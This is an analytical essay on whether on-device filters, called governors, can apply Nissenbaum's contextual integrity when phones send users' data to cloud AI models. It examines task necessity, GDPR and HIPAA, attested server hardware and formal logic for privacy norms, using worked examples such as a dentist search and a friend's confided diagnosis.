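Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's most important criticism for a governor concerns the second thesis. They say the studies they audited mostly treat a context as a local setting for a given task, and that defining context this way leads to different and often incorrect readings of the norms. They class the three designs closest to a governor, by Bagdasaryan et al., Hartmann et al. and Ngong et al., as data minimization.

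The charge is correct as a reading of Nissenbaum. How much it matters in practice is less clear, because the audit compares the studies with the theory and doesn't measure how often a task-based filter decides wrongly. A task-based filter would probably make the decisions that health care norms require for most of Ana's seven units. The two can differ in the chemotherapy taxi example, because the task is the same in both versions but the norm changes with the relationship.

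The audit is also uneven. According to the audit, the seven studies that meet the third thesis describe the actors by their proper roles, but in one of them, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' design, the sender is just an agent acting for the user. That design also assumes that the subject is always the user, which does not hold for Ana's mother.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that a filter may borrow from contextual integrity to minimize data, as long as its designers do not claim that it preserves privacy as the theory defines it. To establish the norms, they recommend deliberation among researchers, officials and industry. Such deliberation could set general rules for assistants but could hardly take place for each task. They also fault the studies for not fully controlling for how a model's answers vary with the wording of the question.

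### Fixing some parameters in advance

Nissenbaum lets designers fix some of an information flow's parameters in suitably closed settings, so she is less strict about them than the audit might suggest. If delegation is such a setting, it matters less that the instruction leaves so much out.

The device maker can largely settle the recipient's side of the flow. It picks the cloud provider and negotiates the contract, so it can establish once what the provider does with requests and build that into the governor. It can also settle the sender's side by deciding that the device acts for its owner and that the maker answers for the device's mistakes.

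The content of the payload is much less predictable. A hospital's access system deals mainly with patients' records, but a phone holds messages and appointments from every part of its owner's life, many of them about other people, and its owner can ask for anything. A governor built only for medical bookings would be much more like the hospital's system, because its designers could list the likely subjects (the owner, her child, a parent in her care) and the dozen or so types of information that a booking involves. Success on such bookings is therefore weak evidence that a governor could handle Ana's other requests.

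A weaker form of Premise 1 holds. The subtask gives the activity and suggests the social domain, the device maker can supply the sender and recipient, and the subject of each unit has to come from the stored data. The transmission principle is still unspecified. The next section considers whether need for the task can serve as that principle, but a governor also has to account for what the provider does after it receives the payload.

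### Retention, training and attested hardware

A governor's control ends when the payload leaves the phone. The provider may then store it, train a model on it or pass it to someone else. Whether it does so depends partly on its terms, which vary with account settings, but not on the wording of the subtask. OpenAI's terms for requests from Apple devices depend on whether the user has signed in. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described Google's terms for the Gemini app in a guide that predates Apple's 2026 overhaul of Siri. By default, Google kept conversations indefinitely, allowed staff to review them and used them for training. If the user switched this off, Google still kept conversations for 72 hours but said that it neither reviewed them nor trained on them. EFF thought this was an internal policy that no technical barrier enforced.

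These terms were for a consumer app, and a controller that reaches the same model through a developer interface may be subject to different ones. Even so, a perfectly filtered payload that mentions Ana's toothache and neighbourhood could stay with a provider for three days or indefinitely, depending on a setting she may never have opened.

With attested hardware, the user no longer has to rely entirely on the provider's word. Before sending a request, the phone requires cryptographic proof of what software the server is running, and it encrypts the request so that only a server with approved software can read it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, lists five requirements for such a system: the server keeps nothing after it answers, technical means enforce the guarantees, no administrator can look into the running system, an attacker cannot single out one user's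 requests, and outside researchers can verify all this.

The same announcement extended the system from Apple's data centres to Google's, where it uses Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Google provides the machines, but Apple controls the software, and Apple's devices trust only what Apple has approved. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Google's hardware isolates the data and keeps it encrypted even during computation. Apple planned to phase in the full protections on Google's servers over the summer of 2026.

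*Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports Apple's claim that it stores no requests and that Google cannot train on them. MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* reports that Apple also says requests are used only to carry out the user's command. If the system works as designed, it limits how data is used after leaving the phone, which a governor does not do. It also makes the cloud model much more like a tool, since no person or company can read what Ana sends.

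The protection covers only some flows. Requests that Apple's devices pass to ChatGPT are subject to OpenAI's terms. Google has a comparable system, Private AI Compute. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* lists it among the technologies that protect data used by proactive features such as Magic Cue, and adds that many other Gemini features run on the infrastructure Google already uses for its other products. The terms that apply to Ana's request may therefore depend on which feature handles it.

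The guarantees can also fail. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) recounts that a security researcher won $150,000 for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. In September, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported an attack on the Intel technology that the Google-hosted version uses. Apple had said in June that it does not rely on such technology alone.

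If the phone sends the chemotherapy note by mistake, the harm is much smaller when the server deletes it unread than when it ends up in a training set. A device maker could therefore reasonably let the governor send more detail to an attested server than to a provider that only promises to restrict what it does with the data.

### What ChatGPT users find appropriate

Users appear to care about such terms, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each respondent rated 30 scenarios in which an outside organisation received their ChatGPT conversations, scoring how appropriate and how concerning each use was on 100-point scales. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, its location and purpose, the topic of the conversations,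 whether the user had consented or at least been informed, whether the data was anonymous, and whether personal identifiers had been removed.

Users disliked nearly all of these information flows. The average score was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Sharing conversations without telling the user scored about 4 points lower on appropriateness than asking for consent beforehand. Leaving identifiers in lowered the score by 2 points, and not anonymizing the data lowered it by a little over 1. Tran and colleagues detected no effect from the recipient, even when comparing a hospital with a big technology company, or from the purpose, which ranged from advertising to fighting terrorism. They conclude that users judge such flows by the transmission principle.

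This contrasts with Martin and Nissenbaum's location surveys, where the recipient mattered most. Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may object to sharing chatbot data whoever receives it. The random combinations may also have weakened the recipient's effect, since they could pair a hospital with personalized advertising or an insurance company with counter-terrorism. The effects that did appear were small. Scenarios where the user was merely informed scored less than half a point lower than those with prior consent, so the estimates do not show that people valued being asked over being told. The published results also give identical figures for two of the locations and two of the recipients. This looks like a copying error, so the finding that location made no difference needs checking.

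It is also debatable whether all three effective factors are transmission principles. Removing a name changes the information itself. A governor can do that on the phone, but it cannot make a provider ask Ana before sharing her conversations. Every scenario concerned "your" conversations, so the survey does not show what respondents would think if the conversations were about someone else, such as Ana's mother.

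Other answers bear more directly on hybrid assistants. Some 82 percent of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 percent their finances. They were much less willing to share their other data. On a scale where 50 was neutral, their average willingness to give chatbots access to their email in return for more personalized responses was 17, and for access to their device it was 21. Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised those averages only to 25 and 27. Tran and colleagues did not ask whether people would be more willing if a filter on the device decided what the chatbot received.

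## Whether need for the task makes a disclosure appropriate

A user who types "Find dentists for Ana" does not state the terms on which Ana's information may pass to the cloud model, so the designer of a governor has to supply them. In Huang and colleagues' version of the five parameters, the user is the sender, the remote model is the recipient, and the transmission principle, which sets those terms, is "task necessity". Premise 2 is that a disclosure is appropriate if the task needs it and inappropriate otherwise.

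### The case for need

Nissenbaum's theory leaves room for a transmission principle based on need. She calls the possible transmission principles endless, and "only if the recipient needs it for the job" has the same form as "only with a warrant". People already follow this principle when they deal with professionals. A patient tells her dentist that she takes blood thinners, which matter if he pulls a tooth, but she doesn't mention her divorce. A hospital expects its nurses to open only the records of patients they are treating.

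The best single argument for need is Huang and colleagues' example of a peanut allergy, which belongs in a request for hiking snacks but not in one for a file-renaming script. The sender, recipient, subject and information type are the same in both messages, so the terms of the flow must account for the difference. The user typed the allergy both times, so the subject's consent can't explain it. The task's need for the information can, because a snack list that ignores the allergy is dangerous, while the script works just as well without it.

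A follower of Nissenbaum could reach the same verdicts by assigning the two messages to different social domains, but would then have to find out each domain's norms. A governor that tests whether the task needs a fact has to read only the request. It doesn't require a record of how the user learned the fact or whom else it concerns. Requiring so little information is a large part of the test's appeal for a small model on a phone.

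But need is less definite than the example suggests. A search for dentists needs a location, but Ana's home neighbourhood and the area around her office would work equally well. Neither is strictly necessary, because the search can use the other, but a governor that withheld both would ruin the search. Need also comes in degrees. The cloud model can list dentists without knowing Ana's insurer, but the list will be more useful if it leaves out those who don't accept her insurance. Huang and colleagues ask what the model needs to give effective help, but a designer still has to decide how effective the help must be.

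*Minim* (2026) describes another filter that decides what to disclose by what the task needs. The filter trims the outline of a web page that browsers give to screen readers, and the paper treats blocking unnecessary disclosure as the central requirement of contextual integrity. In one test, the developers kept the page the same but changed the user's goal to just browsing. The filter then rated the checkout and submit buttons as much less necessary, and it still removed most of the sensitive material that the user's goal did not require. Its judgements of need therefore follow the task. The test could not establish that need is the right norm, because the developers defined perfect compliance as removing every irrelevant item.

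People's own judgements would be better evidence, and a little of this evidence exists. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty of the University of Chicago interviewed 19 high school students about the software their schools use. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, the students judged data sharing mainly by its purpose rather than by the type of information, and an educational purpose often made them comfortable with flows that might otherwise have worried them. But the recipient still mattered, as students were happiest for their parents to see the data and much more worried about their classmates seeing it. The students also couldn't refuse the software, so some of their apparent approval may have been resignation.

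### Necessity in data protection law

Lawmakers have relied on necessity for decades. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Unveils Paper on State Data Minimization Trends* traces data minimization to the American Privacy Act of 1974 and the fair-information principles of the same period. In the European Union, Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of processing. The word "adequate" guards against removing too much and the rest of the phrase against disclosing too much, which are the two errors a governor can make. In the United States, HIPAA requires hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to limit a disclosure to the minimum necessary. A hospital billing an insurer should include the treatment and its date but leave out the rest of the patient's chart.

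In both laws, however, necessity limits disclosures that some other provision has already permitted. Under the GDPR, a company must first have a lawful ground for using the data. One such ground is that the processing is necessary for a contract with the person whom the data concerns. This comes close to premise 2, but it covers only the person who made the contract. A company that Ana hires can rely on it for her own details but needs another ground for her mother's. Health data also requires a further justification, such as explicit consent. Under HIPAA, likewise, an employer might need a worker's diagnosis to plan shifts, but that need would not give the employer a right to get it from the worker's doctor.

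HIPAA also exempts some disclosures from the minimum-necessary standard, including those between clinicians for treatment. A family doctor may therefore send a specialist a patient's whole file, including pages that the specialist turns out not to need. Clinicians often can't tell in advance which old test result will matter. The exemption weighs against premise 2 because American law allows some unneeded disclosures in health care, where people most expect discretion.

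Laws also differ on which purpose determines what is "necessary". Many American state laws let a company collect whatever is necessary for the purposes it has announced, an approach lawyers call procedural minimization. Newer laws, such as Maryland's 2024 law, limit collection to what is necessary for the product or service the consumer requested. A governor follows this stricter model because it measures need against the task the user requested, although the local controller writes the wording of the subtask.

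### What Nissenbaum objects to

Nissenbaum illustrates her rejection of data minimization with Alice and Bob, the characters cryptographers use in their examples, and Eve, who overhears them. For Nissenbaum, whether Eve's overhearing violates their privacy depends on the norms, since Eve might be a spy, their interpreter, or a friend at the same table. A security engineer counts whatever reaches Eve as a leak, but Nissenbaum writes that contextual integrity does not treat every leak as a privacy harm or every collection of data as a violation.

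This rules out minimization as a definition of privacy, but it does not refute premise 2, which concerns only one kind of flow. The designers of a governor could ask for the same allowance for need that Nissenbaum makes for consent in an app for friends. They should get it if need and appropriateness nearly always coincide in people's requests. The table gives a case for each combination of the two.

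| | Appropriate to send | Inappropriate to send |
|---|---|---|
| The subtask needs it | The user's peanut allergy, for a list of hiking snacks | A friend's illness, which he revealed in confidence, for advice about a walking holiday; a father's schizophrenia, for advice from a provider that keeps the conversation |
| The subtask does not need it | A lawyer's law school, for proofreading the biography on her firm's website | The chemotherapy of Ana's mother, for a search for dentists |

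If premise 2 were true, the top right and bottom left cells would be empty.

### A father's schizophrenia

A woman lives with her father, who has schizophrenia and has stopped taking his medication. She asks her phone how to persuade him to see his psychiatrist. The cloud model needs the diagnosis because the advice would be different if he had dementia or disliked the side effects of a blood pressure pill. An on-device filter that tests only for need will therefore send the diagnosis.

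Her father hasn't agreed to this, and he may not accept the diagnosis. Nissenbaum mentions that a health system might reasonably treat mental disorders as more sensitive than most medical conditions, and share information about them with fewer recipients and on stricter terms. But people who care for a sick relative describe the illness to nurses, helplines and support groups all the time, and patients would be worse off if they couldn't. Most people would probably see nothing wrong with the daughter asking a mental health helpline the same question.

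A helpline, though, usually promises confidentiality, and a cloud provider may not. The diagnosis is equally necessary whichever she asks, so need can't be why one disclosure seems acceptable and the other doubtful. If the server deletes the request unread, the case is again close to the one in the top left cell.

Removing the father's name doesn't fully protect his privacy if the daughter has signed in, because the provider knows who she is and "my father" then identifies one man. Changing "my father" to "a relative" would be vaguer and would hardly affect the advice. Task-scoped disclosure already requires the least specific form that suffices, so a good governor might make this change without considering whose privacy is at stake. However, it would have to detect that an ordinary word like "father" can identify someone.

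### An illness told in confidence

Now suppose Ana's friend Daniel has told her he has Parkinson's disease, and she has promised to keep it to herself. They are planning a walking holiday, and she asks her phone how to choose routes he can manage. Her controller drafts a payload that includes his name, his diagnosis and the dates of the trip. The cloud model needs the diagnosis to give useful advice, but sending it with his name breaks her promise, and better advice doesn't justify that.

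Nissenbaum gives starker examples of broken confidences, such as a friend who reveals the details of someone's troubled marriage and a priest who divulges a confession. A priest who wanted a language model's advice on what to say to a penitent would have to repeat what he had heard. The more the advice depended on the confession, the more of it he would have to repeat, so in this case a greater need for disclosure would make the breach worse.

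Someone reading the promise strictly might overlook a remedy in Daniel's case. Ana's phone could send a question about what makes a long walk easier for someone with Parkinson's disease. The question would include the diagnosis but reveal nothing about Daniel, much as Ana could look up the disease in a library without betraying him. The task requires this type of information but not its connection to a particular person. Many disclosures in the top right cell can probably be repaired this way, which makes need a better norm than the examples first suggest.

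Some tasks require information that could identify someone. If Ana wants to know whether Daniel qualifies for a clinical trial, the model needs his age, his symptoms, the drugs he takes and how far he can travel, and those facts together may identify him. If she wants help organising a fundraiser for his treatment, his identity is part of the task. A filter that relies on need would approve both disclosures. Huang and colleagues' benchmark includes requests about relatives, friends and colleagues, but its labels depend on whether the task needs a piece of text, so a filter could score perfectly on it and still disclose what Daniel told Ana in confidence.

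### Unneeded details that do no wrong

A lawyer asks her assistant to correct the grammar of the biography on her firm's website. The cloud model can fix the sentences without knowing where she studied, and a governor could replace the name of the law school with a placeholder. But Nissenbaum notes that clients expect lawyers to share their educational credentials, and this lawyer has already published hers, so sending the name violates no norm. Such cases are common, since people often ask language models to polish text they wrote for the public.

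*Minim* is meant to block whatever the task doesn't need, even when the information is harmless. Huang and colleagues state an equally strict rule, but they count an unneeded detail as an error only if it is also sensitive. Their working standard therefore allows some harmless details the task doesn't need, which brings it closer to Nissenbaum's theory than their stated rule is. But it again relies on a judgement about which information is sensitive, the same judgement that made redaction by category unreliable.

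Even the peanut allergy is a little hard to place when the user wants a file-renaming script. Telling a programmer about her own allergy would be irrelevant, but few people would call it a violation of her privacy. If she included it on purpose, the message arguably belongs in the bottom left cell with the lawyer's. It belongs in the bottom right if the controller added the allergy from her profile without telling her, as Ana's phone did with the chemotherapy note. The task doesn't need the allergy in either case, but the user chose to send it only in the first.

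A governor that removed the mention of the allergy anyway would do almost no harm, because the script would be just as good. Mistakes in the bottom left cell usually make the assistant less convenient or its answers worse, while a mistake in the top right cell can expose information about someone who never used the assistant.

### Gaming one principle or both

In *Integrating Contextual Integrity and Data Minimization*, a presentation at the 2026 symposium, Noah Apthorpe proposed using the two together. The published account is a summary by the symposium's notetakers, so some of the emphasis may be theirs.

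By that account, each principle has a weakness that a company can exploit. It can get around contextual integrity through "context gaming", which means shaping people's expectations or using misleading design until a questionable flow appears normal. It can get around data minimization by defining its purpose so broadly that almost anything becomes necessary. Apthorpe argued that these weaknesses barely overlap. Asking about social norms may reveal a flow that a company has justified with an overly broad purpose, and asking what a function technically requires may reveal a flow that misleading design has made people accept. His examples were age checks on the chat service Discord and Meta's use of AI to personalise advertising.

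A disclosure can be necessary for a task and still be inappropriate. For example, a photograph of an identity document may be necessary to check that someone is an adult, yet people may not expect to give one to a chat service. In advertising, the problem is more often the purpose. If the stated aim is to show each person the most relevant advertisement, nearly every fact about that person is useful.

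Both weaknesses apply to a governor. The controller can word the subtask broadly, and the cloud model can enlarge the need further by requesting more information. If it replies to Ana's phone that it could recommend a better dentist given her medical history and income, it may be right, and the task now seems to need both. Expectations are just as easy to shape. If phones send whole profiles by default for a few years, people may come to regard that as normal. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, cites an older criticism by the legal scholar Lisa Austin that once a society is used to public surveillance, a theory that judges by settled norms can no longer explain what is wrong with that surveillance.

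Prégent adds that an evaluator can influence the result by choosing what to compare a new practice with. In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum compared web searches with looking things up in a library, where librarians keep readers' enquiries confidential, and concluded that search companies should do the same. Prégent replies that the library's norms are legitimate because they developed in the library, so an evaluator can't simply move them to the web. Likewise, a designer who compared the cloud model to a doctor's receptionist would get stricter norms than one who compared it to a pocket calculator. This criticism applies less to Nissenbaum's 2019 version of the theory, because it no longer requires a comparison. Prégent's other criticism still applies, which is that several norms usually compete in any setting and the choice between them depends on the evaluator's own politics and ethics.

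Apthorpe's proposal is sound but limited. A governor that had to satisfy both principles would be harder to game than one that had to satisfy only one, but the protection is weaker if one company controls how both are applied. The maker of Ana's phone writes the program that words the subtask and designs the screens that tell her what to expect, so a single software update could make the subtask call for more of her information and lead her to expect less privacy. Requiring both principles also means withholding the lawyer's law school, although nobody objects to sending it.

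### Whether an appropriate flow still costs privacy

Wushanley, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of Michigan, challenged Nissenbaum's account in the same session. Her talk, *Contextual Integrity's Privacy Problem*, described a "stoppage problem". She argued that privacy disputes are very often about whether to let information through or hold it back. Her example was a doctor who must decide whether to report a patient's disease to the health authorities or to people the patient may have infected.

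Nissenbaum and Wushanley could both approve of the report. For Nissenbaum, it may be an appropriate flow of information, in which case the patient loses no privacy. On Wushanley's view, the patient loses some privacy, but other people's health justifies the loss. She accepts that privacy constrains information sharing, but weighs it against other goods, including public safety, justice and liberty. Audience members objected that stopping a flow doesn't automatically protect privacy. People can keep information secret without any right or legitimate reason to do so, whereas privacy concerns justified limits on access.

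The disagreement matters in practice for the father with schizophrenia. Suppose his daughter's question is appropriate, all things considered. If an appropriate flow involves no loss of privacy, there is no further reason for a governor that has approved the diagnosis to look for vaguer wording. If her father still loses some privacy, there is reason for the governor to write "a relative", to prefer a server that deletes the request, and to check whether a general answer would do. Wushanley's account therefore better explains why a governor should look for the least specific form that suffices. Nissenbaum could build the same requirement into the transmission principle, for example "in confidence, and in no more detail than the advice requires", but her claim that appropriate flows involve no loss doesn't explain why anyone should want that requirement.

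Nissenbaum's strategic reason for avoiding talk of loss is still serious. Wushanley acknowledged that picturing privacy as a barrier encourages scepticism about it, but thought it better to accept the picture and argue about when a loss is worth it. That position carries a risk for a filter that makes many small decisions a day for a user who wants answers, because the user benefits immediately and the loss often falls on somebody else.

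### Need as a default

Need is therefore not enough to make a disclosure appropriate. It comes closest when the information is about the user herself, because by asking for the snack list she has more or less asked her phone to send what the list depends on. Even then, the task may not be worth the disclosure. A man who asks for travel insurance quotes may not realise that an accurate quote requires his HIV status, and he may prefer a rough estimate once he does. A governor that checks only whether the search needs the fact will send it. A better governor would ask him first when the information is sensitive and he hasn't mentioned it in the request.

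A disclosure can also be appropriate without being needed, as the lawyer's biography and the family doctor's referral both show. Need is still a good working rule, because most of what a governor withholds as unneeded is like Ana's member number, whose absence will not matter. The rule works badly where relevance is hard to predict. For example, an old prescription may be the cause of an unexplained symptom, and a model that receives only what seemed relevant beforehand may miss it.

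Premise 2 is best read as making need the basis for a default. Unneeded information stays on the phone unless the user deliberately included it and it concerns nobody else. Information the task needs may be sent if it is the user's own, though in serious cases the filter asks the user first. If the information concerns another person or was given to the user in confidence, need is a reason to consider sending it but doesn't by itself justify doing so. Necessity works similarly in the GDPR and HIPAA, where it applies to disclosures that have a separate justification.

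### A second test for other people's information

Such cases call for a second test, which should start with its easiest step, trying to remove the link to the person. The governor checks whether the subtask would succeed if the payload contained the information but didn't indicate whom it concerned. For Daniel's walking holiday it would, so the phone sends a general question about Parkinson's disease. This step is the easiest because it requires no knowledge of promises or relationships.

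If the link has to stay, the governor needs a record of how the information reached the phone. A diagnosis that Daniel announced to all his friends differs from one that he asked Ana to keep to herself, although the words in the working state may be identical. The store would have to record, with each fact, whom it concerns, who supplied it and on what terms. Phones already hold some of this, since a message has a sender. They rarely hold the terms, because people seldom write that a message is confidential, and often the setting alone makes that clear.

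The test also has to cover what the provider does with the data afterwards, the user's relationship to the subject (which decided the chemotherapy taxi case), and the purpose of the request. It is appropriate for a daughter who looks after her father to describe his illness in order to help him, but not for someone who is only curious about it.

Some information should perhaps stay on the phone regardless of the other considerations. *CA-CI*, by Roemmich, Martin and Schaub, offers a model for such a limit. It combines contextual integrity with the capabilities approach, a theory of justice based on what people are really able to do and to be. A flow must be contextually appropriate and also leave the people it affects above a threshold of dignity. They developed this model for the governance of AI systems under European law, and turning a threshold of dignity into something a phone can check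 would take considerable work. The two-part structure would be easier to adapt. A fixed rule could, for instance, prohibit sending a confession, however useful it would be to the task.

The test would need exceptions too. If Daniel collapses on the walk and Ana asks her phone what to do, the phone should send the cloud model his Parkinson's diagnosis and the drugs he takes, whatever she promised. Confidentiality between friends is meant to protect the friend who confided, and he would almost certainly want her to break it. The same argument is dangerous in less urgent cases, because people easily convince themselves that a disclosure is for someone else's good.

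When the phone doesn't have the facts it needs, it can ask the user. Ana can't consent on Daniel's behalf, but she knows what he asked of her, and her answer to a short question such as "Did he tell you this in confidence?" would settle more than any analysis of the subtask. Frequent questions would annoy her, and she would soon tap "yes" or "no" without reading them. The governor should therefore ask only when the task needs the information, a general version won't do, and the working state doesn't record the terms on which the information was shared.

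## Writing privacy norms as rules a device can check

Under premise 3, Ana's phone can apply the right norm reliably, within seconds and before anything leaves the device. One way to do this reliably is to write the norms as explicit rules and have an ordinary program check each unit against them. The program would give the same answer every time, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could look up the rule behind it. Most of the early work on such rules dealt with hospitals and banks.

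### Norms that permit and norms that forbid

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2006) puts parts of Nissenbaum's theory into formal logic. In its model, agents act in roles such as doctor or patient and send each other messages about a subject. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues) explains that these exchanges form a *trace*, an alternating sequence of states and actions. Each state records the agents' roles and knowledge, and a message can add to what its recipient knows. A privacy policy separates the traces that respect privacy from those that don't.

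The policy consists of two kinds of norm. A *positive norm* permits a flow if some condition holds. For example, HIPAA permits a hospital to disclose a patient's record for treatment. A *negative norm* permits a flow only if its condition holds, so it forbids every flow that fails the condition. For example, HIPAA forbids disclosing psychotherapy notes without the patient's authorization, with a few exceptions.

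A flow is allowed when at least one positive norm permits it and no negative norm forbids it:

maysend(p₁, p₂, m) = (φ⁺₁ ∨ φ⁺₂ ∨ …) ∧ (φ⁻₁ ∧ φ⁻₂ ∧ …)

Here p₁ is the sender, p₂ the recipient and m the message. Each φ⁺ is a positive norm and each φ⁻ is a negative norm. The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Negative norms therefore take precedence. If a hospital wants to send psychotherapy notes to another clinic for treatment, the permission for treatment applies, but the hospital still needs the patient's authorization.

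Norms can also depend on past events or require future ones. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), an American law on financial privacy, a bank may share a customer's data with an outside company only if it has already given her the chance to opt out and she has not done so. The bank must also send her a privacy notice at least once every 365 days. A rule on Ana's phone might require that she has confirmed she may share a friend's diagnosis, or that the provider delete the request within a day. The phone can look up her confirmation, but when it sends the request, it can't check that the provider will delete it.

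In *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) added purposes, clock times and changing roles to the logic. They then encoded the parts of both laws that govern the transmission of information, which took about 120 pages including the legal text and explanations. The work exposed a loophole in GLBA, which limits what an outside company may do with a bank's data only if the company got the data directly from the bank. If that company passes the data to another, the second can pass it on freely. A phone maker whose rules covered only the first recipient of a payload would leave the same gap.

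### One clause of HIPAA in symbols

Section 164.506(c)(2) of HIPAA lets hospitals and other organisations under the law disclose health information so that a provider can treat someone. DeYoung and colleagues write it as a positive norm:

activerole(p₁, covered-entity) ∧ activerole(p₂, provider(q)) ∧ (t ∈ phi) ∧ (u ∈ treatment(p₂))

All four conditions must hold:

- **activerole(p₁, covered-entity):** the sender is currently acting as an organisation that HIPAA covers.
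- **activerole(p₂, provider(q)):** the recipient is currently acting as a health care provider to q, the person the information is about.
- **t ∈ phi:** the information type, t, is a kind of protected health information, or "phi".
- **u ∈ treatment(p₂):** the purpose of the message, u, is a kind of treatment by the recipient. Giving a blood test would count.

The symbol ∈ means "is a kind of". The original uses one subscript for types and another for purposes, because each has its own hierarchy.

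A family doctor who sends a cancer diagnosis to the patient's oncologist meets all four conditions. Sending it to the patient's employer fails the second condition, so the doctor would need a different positive norm, such as one that applies when the patient has signed a release.

### Ana's payload as seven pairs

The HIPAA clause doesn't help Ana's phone, which is not a covered entity, so somebody would have to write norms for it. A positive norm for her request might be:

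activerole(p₁, assistant(q)) ∧ activerole(p₂, search-service) ∧ (t ∈ search-detail) ∧ (u ∈ find-care(q))

The sender must be acting as an assistant to the person the information is about, the recipient must be acting as a search service, and the purpose must be to find care for that person. "Search-detail" is a list the designer draws up in advance, which might contain the person's neighbourhood, insurer and free times.

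The designer might add two negative norms:

(t ∈ account-number) ⊃ activerole(p₂, biller(q))

(t ∈ health) ∧ ¬activerole(p₁, assistant(q)) ⊃ earlier(consents(q, p₂, t))

The symbol ⊃ means "only if" when read from left to right, and ¬ means "not". Under the first norm, an account number may go only to an organisation that bills the person or her insurer. Under the second, health information about anyone other than the phone's owner may go to a recipient only if that person previously agreed to that recipient getting it.

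Each unit of the payload becomes a pair, (q, t), of a subject and an information type.

| Unit | Pair | Does the positive norm permit it? | Does a negative norm forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth pain | (Ana, symptom) | No | No |
| Home address | (Ana, street-address) | No, but it permits her neighbourhood | No |
| Insurer's name | (Ana, insurer) | Yes | No |
| Member number | (Ana, account-number) | No | Yes |
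| Free times | (Ana, free-times) | Yes | No |
| Mother's chemotherapy | (mother, treatment) | No | Yes, unless her mother has agreed |
| Former dentist's name | (Ana, former-dentist) | No | No |

The rules are enough to decide that the phone should withhold Ana's member number from the search service. The number comes from a labelled field in her profile, so its type is already recorded, and the search service doesn't bill anyone. When Ana later books an appointment, the recipient will be a dental practice that bills her insurer, so a positive norm for bookings could let the number through. Redaction by category can't distinguish the two cases because it ignores the recipient.

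The rule about her mother's chemotherapy is just as clear, but the phone has to recognise what the rule applies to. The calendar entry may read only "Mum chemo Thurs". DeYoung and colleagues write contains(m, q, t) to mean that message m contains information of type t about person q. They could not define this for free text and left it to human judgement, although all but one of the clauses they encoded from the two laws depend on it. A phone would probably have to use its small language model to label the information, so the labels would be inexact even though the rules are exact.

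### When no norm applies

The phone can classify Ana's tooth pain and identify whom it concerns, but neither law nor custom settles whether that information may go to a general-purpose model. The formula still has to return an answer, which depends on the default.

HIPAA forbids whatever it doesn't expressly permit. DeYoung and colleagues count 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions in the parts of HIPAA they encoded. GLBA has 5 negative norms, 10 exceptions and no positive norms, so it permits whatever it doesn't forbid.

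Under HIPAA's default of denial, Ana's phone would withhold the fact that she has tooth pain. The cloud model could still look for dentists, but it might list orthodontists or practices with no urgent appointments. The default would be more harmful for a request that no designer had foreseen, such as help with a letter to her landlord about damp, because the phone would withhold everything the letter was about. Default denial is easier for a health care law because the organisations it covers do a limited range of well-known jobs.

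Under GLBA's default of permission, the phone would send the tooth pain, but also the name of Ana's former dentist, because no one had written a norm about patients who leave their dentists. It would send her street address too, unless a norm forbade it. Designers would therefore have to foresee every harmful flow. If the default were denial instead, the phone would block any useful flow they had failed to foresee.

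Nissenbaum's theory fits default permission better, since a flow that violates no norm counts as appropriate. But a norm may be missing only because the practice is new. Nissenbaum recommends an ethical evaluation in such cases, which a phone can't do while Ana waits for a list of dentists.

A split default would handle Ana's payload better than either default alone. The phone could send what she typed herself unless a norm forbids it, and withhold what the controller added unless a norm permits it. It would then send her mention of tooth pain but withhold the former dentist's name. The phone would need to record where each unit came from, which is much easier than deciding what it means. It would still need the negative norm to withhold health information about other people, because users often type that themselves.

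A phone should treat a missing fact differently from a missing norm. Suppose Ana asks about a clinical trial for her friend Daniel, and the phone has no record of whether he agreed to share his diagnosis. Datta and colleagues allow each condition to be true, false or unknown. Their program checks as much of the policy as it can and returns the conditions it could not settle. In this case it would return only Daniel's consent, and the phone could ask Ana whether he had agreed.

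They designed the program mainly to audit hospital logs. In tests on simulated logs, it could check compliance with the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule, leaving subjective conditions to human auditors. Hospitals have good reason to check after a record is opened, because delaying access could harm a patient. An audit of Ana's phone might find a mistake, but only after the provider had received the information.

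### Acting for a purpose

Even if the phone can identify a message's sender, recipient and contents, it may not be able to determine the purpose. Datta and colleagues leave the condition u ∈ treatment(p₂) in the HIPAA clause to a human expert, although it looks no harder to check than the others, because a message doesn't show what it is for.

Datta's proposed use parameter would make purpose part of the norm. Nissenbaum conceded only that it "might, after all, be a necessary antidote" to the present policy environment, and she kept five parameters in her statement of the theory. Since she lets almost any condition serve as a transmission principle, "only for treatment" could arguably already be one.

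A separate parameter for purpose would make it easier to ask whether the purpose still binds the recipient after the information arrives. Under HIPAA, a hospital may give a public health authority information to control a disease, but DeYoung and colleagues found nothing in the law about whether the authority may later use it for something else. Strict limits protect privacy better but can defeat the original purpose. If a doctor sends blood to a laboratory for analysis and forgets to allow billing, the laboratory may not do the test. The same question about later use arises when Ana's phone sends her symptoms to find a dentist and the AI provider wants to train a model on them.

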